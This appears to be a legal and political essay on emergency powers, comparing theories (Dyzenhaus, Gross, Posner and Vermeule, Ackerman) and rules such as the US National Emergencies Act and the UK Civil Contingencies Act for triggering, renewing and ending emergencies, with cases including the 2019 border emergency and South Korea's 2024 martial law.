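Dyzenhaus calls a situation with no legal limits a "black hole", as when a prisoner gets no hearing. He calls one with only nominal limits a "grey hole", as when a prisoner gets a hearing before a panel that always accepts the government's word. He cites Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission as one example of better design. In this tribunal, security-cleared lawyers can challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it.

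The prisoner in the grey hole may not be worse off. Even a feeble hearing forces the government to admit that it is holding someone and to write down a reason, which a journalist or a braver judge may use later. But the legal scholar George Alexander, whom Gross quotes, thought that a court's approval protects military decisions that would otherwise lose political support. American courts never approved the Vietnam War, so people remained free to argue about whether it was legitimate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone outside government reads the record. The warning that a weak check is worse than none is fair for some checks but too strong as a general rule.

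A different objection to the second premise is that judges tend to defer to the government when restraint matters most, a point on which Gross agrees with Posner and Vermeule. Dyzenhaus can reply that past failures are a reason to design better institutions. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because every failure can be attributed to bad design while successes still count as confirmation. The theory can only be properly tested by examining particular institutions one at a time.

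### Does emergency power ratchet upwards?

The second premise in Gross's argument, that adapted law outlives the danger, is a version of the ratchet claim, which holds that governments never fully give back the powers they gain in an emergency. If the claim is true, each emergency does more harm than is apparent at the time, and even a well-judged emergency measure does lasting damage.

The American economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew. He argued that government expands during a war or a depression and shrinks afterwards, but not back to where it would otherwise have been. The crisis leaves behind agencies, statutes and court rulings, as well as a public that has become used to a larger government and objects less the next time. History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* stresses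 that government can grow in scope and power as well as in spending, and that there is no convenient series of numbers for the first two.

John Q (2010), writing on the blog Crooked Timber, describes a ratchet as a mechanism that is stable wherever it rests and that moderate force can move in one direction. Anyone who claims that government power works this way therefore has to explain both why it rises easily and why it doesn't fall back. Fear and public support explain the rise fairly well, but it is harder to explain why power doesn't fall back.

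According to Gross, Irish legislators passed emergency laws against terrorism, which the police stretched, at first in pursuing terrorists. The courts and the public accepted this. The police then used the powers against ordinary criminals, and hardly anybody noticed when the legislature finally wrote them into ordinary criminal law. Gross also describes how Israeli governments came to use emergency orders to send strikers back to work even when nothing was urgent, because ordering was easier than negotiating.

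Posner and Vermeule doubt the theory because it lacks a mechanism that lets power rise and stops it from falling. They say it also assumes that people who agree to new powers in an emergency somehow fail to see that they will never get the old limits back. They think new technology and a changing population explain the growth of the executive better than repeated emergencies do, and they note that individual rights have expanded too. Powers have often receded once the danger passed. Gross himself cites scholars who believe that Americans' liberties have fared better in each successive war.

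American wartime rationing ended within two years of the end of the Second World War, so the ratchet is false as a claim that emergency measures never end. But at least one mechanism can make emergency powers hard to remove even when everyone acts rationally. Congress can give a president a new power by simple majorities if the president signs the bill. If the president later vetoes a repeal, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to take the power back. Even without a veto, legislators have to spend time on a danger that voters have stopped thinking about.

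Distinguishing between using a power and having it resolves much of the disagreement. Governments often stop using emergency powers when the danger passes, as Posner and Vermeule's side predicts. They lose the legal authority much less often, which is how the United States accumulated dormant emergency provisions. The law professor Bruce Ackerman, who fears a new round of repression after every terrorist attack, would make emergency powers lapse unless growing majorities of legislators renewed them.

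### A 30% chance of catastrophe

Suppose the official in charge of a river district believes there is a 30% chance that a dam will fail tonight and drown the town below. There is no time to evacuate the town. Opening the gates would empty the reservoir safely but ruin the harvest on the farms along the river. No statute allows the official to open the gates. Once the reservoir is empty, engineers can examine the dam and say whether it would have held.

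Under the cost rule that applied in Guadeloupe, the gates should be opened if the loss from a failure is more than about 3.3 times the cost of the flooding (1 divided by 0.3). The loss of a town would easily exceed 3.3 times the loss of a harvest, but the legal authority to open the gates is missing.

Under Schmitt's theory, a district official should only find out who decides, ask that person what to do, and obey. The person who decides is the head of state, or whoever can in fact suspend the law. The 30% figure is irrelevant because the theory contains no threshold. If the wall turns out to be sound, the farmers have nobody to complain to, because the person who decided that there was an emergency also decides when normal life has resumed and what compensation, if any, the farmers receive.

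Posner and Vermeule's approach supports opening the gates. On this view, a rational legislature would surely have granted the power if it had thought of it, and judges should afterwards read the existing statutes generously and defer to the official. They should also judge the decision by what the official knew that night, so it isn't wrong just because the wall turned out to be sound. The approach is weak in leaving any penalty to politics, because the district official may never stand for election and a few dozen angry farmers are unlikely to bring down the government that employs the official.

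Under Gross's model, the official may open the gates but must immediately announce that this was illegal and explain the decision. If the engineers then find that the wall was sound, the farmers can sue, a prosecutor may bring charges, and the legislature may or may not pay the damages. Suppose ten officials each act on an accurate estimate of a 30% chance that the threat is real. On average, seven of them will have responded to a false alarm, and a public that judges by results will punish those seven even though all ten made the right decision.

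Gross accepts that the public may disagree in hindsight or get it wrong. He also cites Frederick Schauer's observation that Americans punish illegal acts that turn out to be unjustified more heavily than they would if the same acts were legal but bad policy. Officials who know this will wait until they are 60% or 80% sure, and some towns will flood before they act. The model works for forecasts only if the public judges officials by what they had good reason to believe, which requires a record made before the engineers inspected the wall.

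Under Dyzenhaus's approach, the official would look for the fastest lawful route, perhaps a duty judge or a minister who can issue a regulation overnight. If there is one, an official who uses it to open the gates has little to fear even if the wall proves sound. The reasons are on file, a reviewer can check whether 30% was an honest estimate, and the farmers can claim compensation. Without such a route, an official who obeys the law leaves the gates shut, with a 30% chance of losing the town. Dyzenhaus would blame the legislature, with some justification, since it could have passed a statute before the dam cracked that allowed officials to open the gates and provided compensation for the farmers.

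## Deciding that an emergency exists when the harm is only predicted

A legislature that wants officials to be able to act lawfully when a dam cracks has to specify in advance when they may do so. This condition, called the trigger, varies widely. One American statute leaves it undefined, while human rights treaties require a danger to the life of the whole nation. The wording matters most when the harm is only predicted, because there is no damage yet to settle whether an emergency exists.

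### How likely, how soon and how bad

Every prediction of harm combines three estimates: how likely the harm is, how soon it would come and how bad it would be. People arguing about emergencies often use the word "imminent" to cover all three, even though a harm can rank high on one and low on another. An asteroid could be certain to hit the Earth and do terrible damage, but not for forty years. A gas leak could have a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding tonight.

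The cost rule applied to Guadeloupe, which favours acting when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, uses likelihood and severity but ignores time. Time matters because officials who wait may learn more. Suppose that acting costs 50, the harm would cost 1,000 and its probability is 10%. Acting is better than never acting, since the expected loss is 100. But suppose also that a test next month will show for certain whether the harm is coming. Officials who wait for the result have only a 10% chance of having to pay the 50, so waiting costs them 5 on average. The danger is that the harm arrives, or becomes unstoppable, before the result does. If *q* is the probability of that, waiting is cheaper when

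$$qL + (p-q)C < C$$

With these figures, officials should wait if *q* is below about 4.7%.

A harm can be years away and still have a high *q*, because officials may have to take the only effective measure this month. The relevant date is the last one on which acting would still help. For floods and riots, that date usually falls shortly before the harm, so imminence is a good enough test. For slower dangers, it can fall decades before the harm.

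### American triggers

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 has the loosest trigger, since it doesn't define the national emergencies it lets the president declare. The Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019) describes how this happened. The House of Representatives' version of the bill set a weak test, requiring the president to find a declaration "essential to the preservation, protection, and defense of the Constitution" and to the country's defence, safety or well-being. A Senate committee removed this test because it thought the wording was too broad and unclear, and worried that it might give presidents a new power to declare emergencies. The committee expected the limits to come from the separate statutes that take effect when an emergency is declared. Some of those statutes do set limits, such as one on military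 construction that applies only to an emergency "that requires use of the armed forces", but many others require nothing beyond the declaration.

A judge who had to define "emergency" could turn to a dictionary. The Congressional Research Service combines Merriam-Webster's entries into a definition, roughly "sudden, unforeseen circumstances that endanger the nation and call for prompt action". This definition suits forecasts badly, because a harm that experts have predicted for years is not unforeseen. Requiring surprise is sensible because legislators who could see a danger coming had time to pass an ordinary law. But if they did nothing, the definition would stop the executive from acting on the forecasts with the longest record of evidence behind them.

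The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents use to freeze assets and restrict trade, sets slightly more conditions for its use. According to govinfo's *War and National Defense*, the official text of that part of federal law, there must be an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A new threat requires a new declaration. "Threat" plainly covers harm that hasn't happened yet, and the president need not show how likely or how near it is. How much the wording limits the president therefore depends largely on whether anyone else may judge what is unusual and extraordinary. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts a 2025 hearing on tariffs at which a government lawyer argued that the words were real limits but that courts could not examine the threat.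 A judge asked how the words could be limits if courts could not review them.

Other American statutes show two ways to tighten a trigger without excluding predictions. One is to say how likely the harm must be. According to the text on govinfo, a sanctions power that Congress added in 2024 covers foreign hacking that is "reasonably likely to result in" a significant threat to national security. The phrase is vague, but an official who uses the power must at least judge how likely the threat is. The other is to name a particular kind of event. The Alien Enemies Act applies when a foreign nation or government has "perpetrated, attempted, or threatened" an invasion or predatory incursion. A threatened invasion has not happened yet, but "invasion" is specific enough for a judge to compare with the facts. In May 2025 Judge Fernando Rodriguez made that comparison and ruled that a Venezuelan gang's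 activities were not an invasion.

### "About to occur" in British law

British ministers have a trigger that covers predicted harm explicitly. Under Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* they can make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They must first be satisfied of three things:

- an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur";
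- new provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it;
- the need for that provision is urgent.

The definition of an emergency includes "an event or situation which threatens serious damage to human welfare", and similar wording covers the environment and national security.

Together, these words cover harm further in the future than "about to occur" suggests. The emergency is the situation that threatens damage, so the damage itself can be some way off. For example, a cracked dam is an emergency from the day the crack appears, even if the wall would hold for months. According to Scottish government guidance from Ready Scotland, ministers may use the powers pre-emptively to prevent or limit an expected emergency, but only as a last resort.

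Most of the restraint therefore comes from the tests of necessity and urgency, which both concern the measure more than the harm. One way for ministers to show necessity is to show that relying on existing law would risk "serious delay", which the Act defines as a delay that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct its prevention. In the waiting calculation, this is a question about *q*, which is a better question than how soon the harm will arrive.

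The Act is less strict about how likely the harm must be. A situation can qualify if it "may cause" loss of life, and the minister only has to be "satisfied" that the conditions hold. However, ministers must state in writing what the emergency is and declare that the regulations are in due proportion to it. The regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

### When treaties let a state suspend rights

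Human rights treaties set their own test for when a state may temporarily suspend some rights, which lawyers call derogation. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty, requires a public emergency "which threatens the life of the nation". Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Both allow only measures "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". Neither article contains the word "imminent", which interpreters introduced later.

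The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a non-binding guide to the Covenant, gives the strictest interpretation. It requires an "exceptional and actual or imminent danger" that affects the whole population and threatens its physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or basic institutions. Economic difficulties alone are not enough. Each measure must also be aimed at an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and governments may not impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The government's own judgement of what the situation requires is not conclusive.

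The European Court of Human Rights started from a similar position. Its registry's *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) sets out the case law. In *Lawless* (1961), the Court described an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints alongside the Court, ruled on Greece's military government in 1969. It required an emergency to be actual or imminent, and ordinary restrictions to be plainly inadequate.

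In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide what an "imminent" emergency was. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty to detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. The detainees argued that there was no actual or imminent emergency. Al-Qaeda had not then carried out an attack in Britain. The judges still accepted that the government could fear an imminent attack, "in that an atrocity might be committed without warning at any time". They said that a state need not wait for disaster to strike, and that a court should judge the threat mainly on the facts known when the state derogated.

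This reading weakens "about to happen" to "could happen at any time". A geologist who expects a fault to slip in the next two centuries, but cannot say when, could truthfully say that it might slip without warning at any time. The condition still had some substance in 2009 because the Special Immigration Appeals Commission had examined secret and open material about planned attacks, and every national judge but one accepted that a credible danger threatened the life of the nation. The exception, Lord Hoffmann, objected on grounds of severity rather than timing. He thought that terrorists could kill many people without endangering the nation's institutions or its existence as a civil community.

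The Court accepted that an emergency existed, but the detainees still won. The Court agreed with Britain's highest court that the detention was disproportionate, because it applied only to foreigners although British citizens posed the same kind of threat.

Governments seldom lose on the question of whether an emergency exists. The European Court of Human Rights generally defers to national authorities on this, and it has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. The guide gives two cases in which governments failed to establish that an emergency existed. One was the Greek colonels' derogation after their coup in 1967. The other was an emergency in the Armenian capital, where the government had not shown that post-election demonstrations threatened the life of the nation.

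### Hungary's unfinished dams

Under international law, a state that breaks a treaty may also plead necessity if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". This is a defence rather than an emergency power, but it led judges to discuss predicted harm in unusual detail.

In 1977 Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia to build the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 it suspended and then abandoned work, fearing damage to groundwater, wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 1997. The court held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough, but added that a peril could count as imminent "however far off it might be" if it was certain and inevitable. The judges wrote that it was hard to see the danger on one stretch of the river as "sufficiently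 certain and therefore 'imminent'".

The judges used "imminent", a word about time, to express likelihood. Under their wording, a disaster sure to happen in eighty years could be imminent, while one with a 10% chance of happening next month might not be. Anyone who uses the word in a statute should decide whether it refers to timing or likelihood.

Hungary also faced a problem of evidence. In June 1989 a committee of its Academy of Sciences reported that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete, so Hungary could not have proved the peril without first letting the project be built. *Buds to Blossom Later* (Nagy, 2022) asks why the Court did not apply the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. The judges had a decent answer on the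 facts, because Hungary could have discharged gravel into the river to counter erosion, treated Budapest's water or continued negotiations that might have changed the project. A drastic measure is less necessary when a milder one keeps later options open.

### Three cases

Three invented cases show how differently these triggers work. In the first, engineers give a cracked dam a 40% chance of failing within five days, and 900 people live below it. In the second, a new virus is spreading abroad. Modellers see a 60% chance of a severe national epidemic within three months, and border quarantine will work only if it begins before the virus arrives. In the third, which resembles some forecasts about AI, respected experts see a 10% chance of a harm that would kill much of the population, but it could come at any time in the next forty years.

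| Trigger | Cracking dam | Pandemic forecast | 10% chance of vast harm, no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | No, unless the cause is foreign | Yes, if the virus comes from abroad | Only if the source is largely foreign |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Yes | Yes, if ordinary law is too slow | Arguable, depending on urgency |
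| European Convention, as Strasbourg reads it | Probably not, because it is too local | Probably | Arguable since 2009 |
| Siracusa Principles | No, because most people are safe | Doubtful until the virus is close | No |
| Necessity in international law | Probably | Only with firm evidence | No |

The dam is the most urgent of the three cases, yet it fails the treaty tests because too few people are in danger. That does not harm the people living below the dam, because human rights law already permits restrictions on movement for public safety, and a government can evacuate the valley without suspending anybody's rights. The American economic powers do not cover the dam either, but only because the crack has no foreign cause. They would cover the pandemic, but freezing assets and blocking transactions would not enforce a quarantine.

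In the pandemic case, the difficulty is that emergency measures are useful before the harm occurs. Britain's official *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* state that a serious enough epidemic can be an emergency, and the Act also covers events outside the country. Under the Siracusa wording, a cautious government might wait until the first domestic cases, when border quarantine would have lost most of its value. When Covid-19 arrived, British ministers used public health law and a new statute instead of the Act. With several weeks' warning of an epidemic, a parliament may have enough time to legislate.

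A predicted harm with no date is the hardest case. A British minister could say that the threatening situation already exists and "may cause" loss of life, but would have to explain why the regulations were needed before Parliament could debate a bill. The minister would usually have no good answer unless somebody planned to take an irreversible step within days, so the Act would probably cover this case only when a chance to prevent the harm was about to disappear. At Strasbourg, a government could argue that the harm might come at any time without warning. But in 2001 Britain had evidence of planned attacks. An expert's estimate of 10% is a different kind of evidence, and the judges might not treat it the same way.

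### Acting before the harm is close

The best reason to act early is that the last chance to do so may come long before the harm. An American court faced this argument in 2026. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered the owner to keep it open. The department renewed the order in August on similar grounds. Its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) quotes a finding that "an emergency exists" because of shortages of electricity and generating facilities, and "other causes".

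If a plant's owner dismantles it and the staff find other jobs, nobody can switch it back on when a shortage comes two winters later. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026) reports that one of the judges raised this problem at the hearing, asking about a case in which "the shortage isn't going to happen for a little while" but somebody has to act now to avert it. S&P Global reported that the region had no blackout warnings as the closure approached.

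In September the three judges unanimously set aside the May order. Greene (2026), in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*, reports that they found the department had not shown the kind of immediate or unforeseen threat that the statute requires. The facts gave the last-chance argument little support. According to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), state regulators and the regional grid operator had already approved the closure and found that new sources would more than replace the lost power. If the department could create an emergency simply by preferring its own forecast to that of the people who normally predict shortages, the normal planning process would count for little. But the ruling came almost sixteen months after the order, and it left in place the later orders that had kept the plant open.

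The case against early action starts from the same example. Diamond quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" and applies it to the national energy emergency. President Trump declared that the country had too little energy generation, while his administration's hostile policy toward wind power contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned wind capacity. Officials might reply that wind is no help on a still evening. But a judge or legislator can fairly ask, without knowing much about electricity, whether a government's other policies are consistent with its forecast.

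A vast predicted harm can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the 10% chance in the third case is spread evenly over forty years, the probability that the harm comes in any one month is about 0.02%. If a decisive test is again a month away, acting now is still better than waiting when the harm would be more than about 4,300 times as bad as the measure, and a harm that killed much of a population could easily be. Without such a test, the same calculation would justify acting every month. An official could always meet a trigger based on this calculation by describing a large enough disaster, and so could a rival who predicts a different disaster and wants the opposite measure. A trigger therefore also needs a minimum likelihood that applies however severe the predicted harm is.

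If a predicted danger has no known date and will last for decades, a legislature normally has time to write ordinary rules for it. This is a good reason to refuse emergency powers in most such cases. It is less convincing when the legislature has had years to act and has not, or when new evidence shows that a decision this week will make the only remedy impossible.

Drafters can meet much of the last-chance argument by requiring officials to show that ordinary law would be too slow and that no milder measure would keep the options open, instead of asking how near the harm is. The British Act already does part of this. None of the triggers quoted here sets a number for likelihood, and a number would be easy to manipulate. If a statute required a 20% chance, a minister who wanted to act would look for a forecaster who said 25%. "Reasonably likely" is less precise, but the minister at least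 has to defend the estimate if someone else is entitled to see the evidence and refuse approval.

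## Approval, renewal and termination by the legislature

In most democracies, the legislature is the body entitled to see the evidence and refuse approval. It may have to approve an emergency at the start, renew it at intervals, or vote to end it. Much depends on what happens by law if legislators do nothing, since doing nothing is easy and often politically safe. Under American law, the emergency continues if Congress does not act.

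### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying how Congress might end a national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The committee discovered three more that were still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). One dated from the banking crisis of 1933, and President Nixon had declared the other two, over a postal strike in 1970 and over trade and currency in 1971. No law set an end date for any of them, so the emergency powers invoked in 1933 were still available forty years later.

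Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, lists three main safeguards:

- An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.
- Congress considers every six months whether to end it.
- Congress can end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature.

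The annual lapse has had little effect because the president can renew an emergency alone, by notifying Congress and the public. On 24 March 2026 President Trump renewed four emergencies, covering South Sudan, foreign hacking, Russia and the trade deficit. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists only one emergency as having expired because it was not renewed. It concerned Russian uranium, and President Obama had already declared a new emergency that protected the same property.

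The six-month review had vigorous supporters at first. During the 1975 House debate, Representative Romano Mazzoli said that Congress was "forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies. But the law only requires each house to "meet to consider a vote", and nothing happens if neither does. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980 under its chairman, Frank Church, who had helped to write the law. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another review until 2005.

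The concurrent resolution gave Congress real power, but the Supreme Court made it unusable in 1983, before Congress had ever tried it. The ruling came in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had decided to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country, and the House of Representatives had overruled them by a vote of its own. Provisions that allow this are called legislative vetoes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha*, the Court rejected them because they let Congress change the law without passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president for signature. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but never goes to the president, so the ruling applied to it too.

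The National Emergencies Act of 1976 allowed Congress to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that Congress lost little in practice, because a president and Congress who disagreed would reach the same impasse under either procedure. He was wrong, because under the 1976 text simple majorities in both houses could have ended the emergency without the president's consent.

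### Two thirds of both houses

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. Under the original Act, the president would have needed the support of half of one house.

On 15 February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border, partly to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency, and again six months later, but Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress did not reach the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

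| Vote in 2019 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| First resolution, February and March | 245–182 | 59–41 |
| Attempt to override the veto, March | 248–181, 38 votes short | No vote |
| Second resolution, September | 236–174 | 54–41 |
| Attempt to override the veto, October | No vote | 53–36, 7 votes short |

Under the 1976 rules the emergency would have ended on 14 March 2019, less than a month after it began, but it lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

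That counterfactual assumes that members would have voted the same way if their votes had counted, but some might not have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* describes two domestic bills that passed the House by more than two thirds. After President Trump vetoed them, the House failed to override him because many Republicans switched sides. Voting against a president is safer when everybody expects a veto, but members also have little reason to risk the president's anger over a vote that won't change the outcome. One House Republican who disliked the tariffs on Canada voted to keep the emergency used to justify them, dismissing the resolution as "a political thing".

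Congress has ended only one emergency under the National Emergencies Act, the one for Covid-19. The resolution passed in early 2023 by 229–197 in the House and 68–23 in the Senate, and President Biden signed it in April. Biden had already announced that the emergency would end in May, so Congress brought the date forward by about a month.

Members have also learned to avoid the vote. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution and the full house three more to vote on it. But the Constitution allows each house to set its own procedures, so a House majority can suspend these deadlines. Democrats passed a rule doing so in 2021 to block a resolution on Covid-19 by Paul Gosar, a Republican. Gosar introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House had to pass a second, broader rule to stop that one too.

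In 2025, Democrats wanted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, and Republicans blocked a House vote by changing how the House counted days. A committee can hold a resolution indefinitely if the calendar day never changes, as Roll Call (2025) explains. The House adopted a rule that each day for the rest of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the purposes of the National Emergencies Act, in wording quoted by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. The Senate voted twice that year to end the emergency, but neither vote had any effect. In February 2026 three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat an extension of the rule, and the House then voted 219–211 to end the emergency. Nine days later the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 economic powers law did not allow the tariffs, as Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem*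 (2026) reports.

As of 24 June 2026, the Brennan Center's list contained 91 emergency declarations made since the Act was passed. Forty-seven were less than a year old or had a current renewal notice, and several more had no recorded end. The oldest still in force was President Carter's of 14 November 1979, which froze Iranian government property.

Not all 47 are failures of the check, because Congress seems content with most sanctions, and a president who renews them is probably doing what a majority wants. In July 2023 the House voted on whether to end five old emergencies, which supported sanctions connected with Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. None of the resolutions got more than 30 votes, and each had at least 381 against it. But the Act cannot separate those emergencies from one that a majority opposes. Contested emergencies have also become more common. Diamond counts orders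 that mention an emergency but do not rely on the 1977 economic powers, and finds that President Trump issued about as many in the first year of his second term as any other president since 2000 issued in a whole presidency.

### Making silence end the emergency

Congress can also take back control without violating *Chadha* by providing that an emergency ends automatically unless both houses pass a law to continue it. If they pass nothing, the president has nothing to veto. Congress can set such terms because, as Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from statutes, not the Constitution.

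The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would end an emergency declaration after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would then require Congress to renew it every year. If Congress did not approve or renew a declaration, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. Members would vote on the powers as well as the declaration, so they could accept that there was an emergency and still strike out a power they thought unnecessary.

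If an emergency expires unless both houses approve it, a majority in either house can end it by withholding approval. Under this rule, the House majority that opposed the border emergency in 2019 would have ended it on 17 March by taking no action.

An emergency everyone supports might lapse because of an unrelated quarrel or a few obstructive senators, but the bill guards against this fairly well. Committees would have ten days to act, Senate debate would be strictly limited, and if an attack prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start only when it could meet.

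The bill also has a much larger gap, because it keeps the old rules for emergencies that rely only on the 1977 economic powers. Those emergencies make up most of the Brennan Center's list. In *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, 2026), Cohen, one of the sponsors, complains that an emergency from the Carter years is still in effect. But that emergency rests on the economic powers, so under the bill the president could go on renewing it alone. The exception has practical value, since Congress would otherwise have to pass dozens of sanctions renewals a year. Still, it is a large exception, and it covers a power that a president recently tried to use to impose worldwide tariffs.

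The idea has supporters in both parties. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced a similar bill in the U.S. Senate, the *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), and the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) included a version of the idea. But a president can veto these bills too. Diamond expects President Trump to do so, and Congress would then need two thirds of both houses to change the rule, the same majority the rule now requires.

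Even if a bill passed, most emergencies might go ahead as before. The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most future declarations under the 2019 version, though they might be fewer or shorter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). Such a bill would still be an improvement, because a president would have to consider whether an emergency could win a vote before declaring it.

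South Africa's constitution already has a stricter rule of this type. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension lasts at most three months. The first extension needs a majority of all members (201 of 400), and later ones need 60% (240). The Assembly must hold a public debate each time.

Covid-19 gave the government a reason to use these powers, but in March 2020 it instead declared a "state of disaster" under a 2002 statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in the Assembly. The state of disaster lasted just over two years. The governing party then had 230 of the 400 seats, so it would have needed at least ten votes from other parties to keep using section 37 powers beyond early July 2020.

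The government partly avoided the check by using disaster law, but that law did not let it suspend constitutional rights, as a state of emergency can. People therefore kept their full right to challenge the restrictions in court. A strict rule for the strongest powers may have pushed the government towards weaker ones. Drafters should still compare the checks in statutes that grant similar powers, because ministers will look for the statute with the easiest renewal.

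### Ackerman's escalating majority

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman extended the South African idea with an escalating majority, a rule under which each renewal needs a larger share of the legislature's votes. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until legislators had time to meet. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. After that, the government would need 60% for the next renewal, 70% for the one after, and 80% for every later one.

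Suppose a chamber has 100 seats, everyone votes, and the government has 58 members who always support it.

| Period | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end it | Opposition votes the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | None | Nobody | 0 |
| Next two months | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 | 2 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 | 12 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 | 22 |

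The government can act alone for about ten weeks. It then has to persuade two opponents, which may be easy, and two months later it has to persuade twelve. Because it knows these votes are coming, it has a reason to treat the opposition well from the first day, share information and leave its more provocative plans out of the emergency measures. This effect on early behaviour may matter more than the final vote.

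The main objection to the last row is that, after about six and a half months, 21 members can end a measure that the other 79 believe is keeping people alive. The 21 may honestly disagree about the danger, but they may also want the government to fail, or want a new motorway in their district in exchange for their votes. The National Emergencies Act has the opposite fault, because 34 senators can keep an emergency in force against the wishes of everyone else in Congress.

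Ackerman could reply that 79 legislators who fail to renew an emergency can still pass an ordinary statute authorising the particular measure. That takes only 51 votes, and six months is usually long enough to write one. This answers most of the objection, but it also weakens the check, because a majority that can't renew an emergency can put the same powers into permanent law, which needs no renewal vote. The scheme therefore works best alongside a constitution that forbids some measures outside an emergency.

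An escalating majority also rests on the assumption that the case for an emergency weakens with time. That is reasonable after a bombing, when the immediate fear is of a second one and each quiet week makes it less likely. But a forecast danger may grow. If engineers think that a dam has a 5% chance of failing this month and a 20% chance by the autumn, the government needs the most votes when the danger is greatest. Legislators may also be unable to tell whether a measure is working or the alarm was false. A government relying on a forecast would have to persuade 22 opponents with evidence that many of them cannot evaluate.

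### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency. Article 77 requires the president to notify the National Assembly and to lift martial law if a majority of all its members demands it. The president cannot veto the demand, so the Assembly has roughly the power that Congress lost in *Chadha*.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government and of siding with "anti-state forces". A military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Soldiers and police went to the Assembly building, where some members climbed the fence to get in and their staff piled furniture against the doors. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, and they voted unanimously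 to lift martial law, which required 151 votes. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m.

The rule worked within hours, against a president who had sent troops. It helped that opposition parties held 192 seats, enough in principle to reach the required 151 votes without Yoon's party, although 18 of its members joined them. Members also had to get into the chamber to vote. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If the soldiers had been more willing, there might have been no vote, and martial law would have continued by default.

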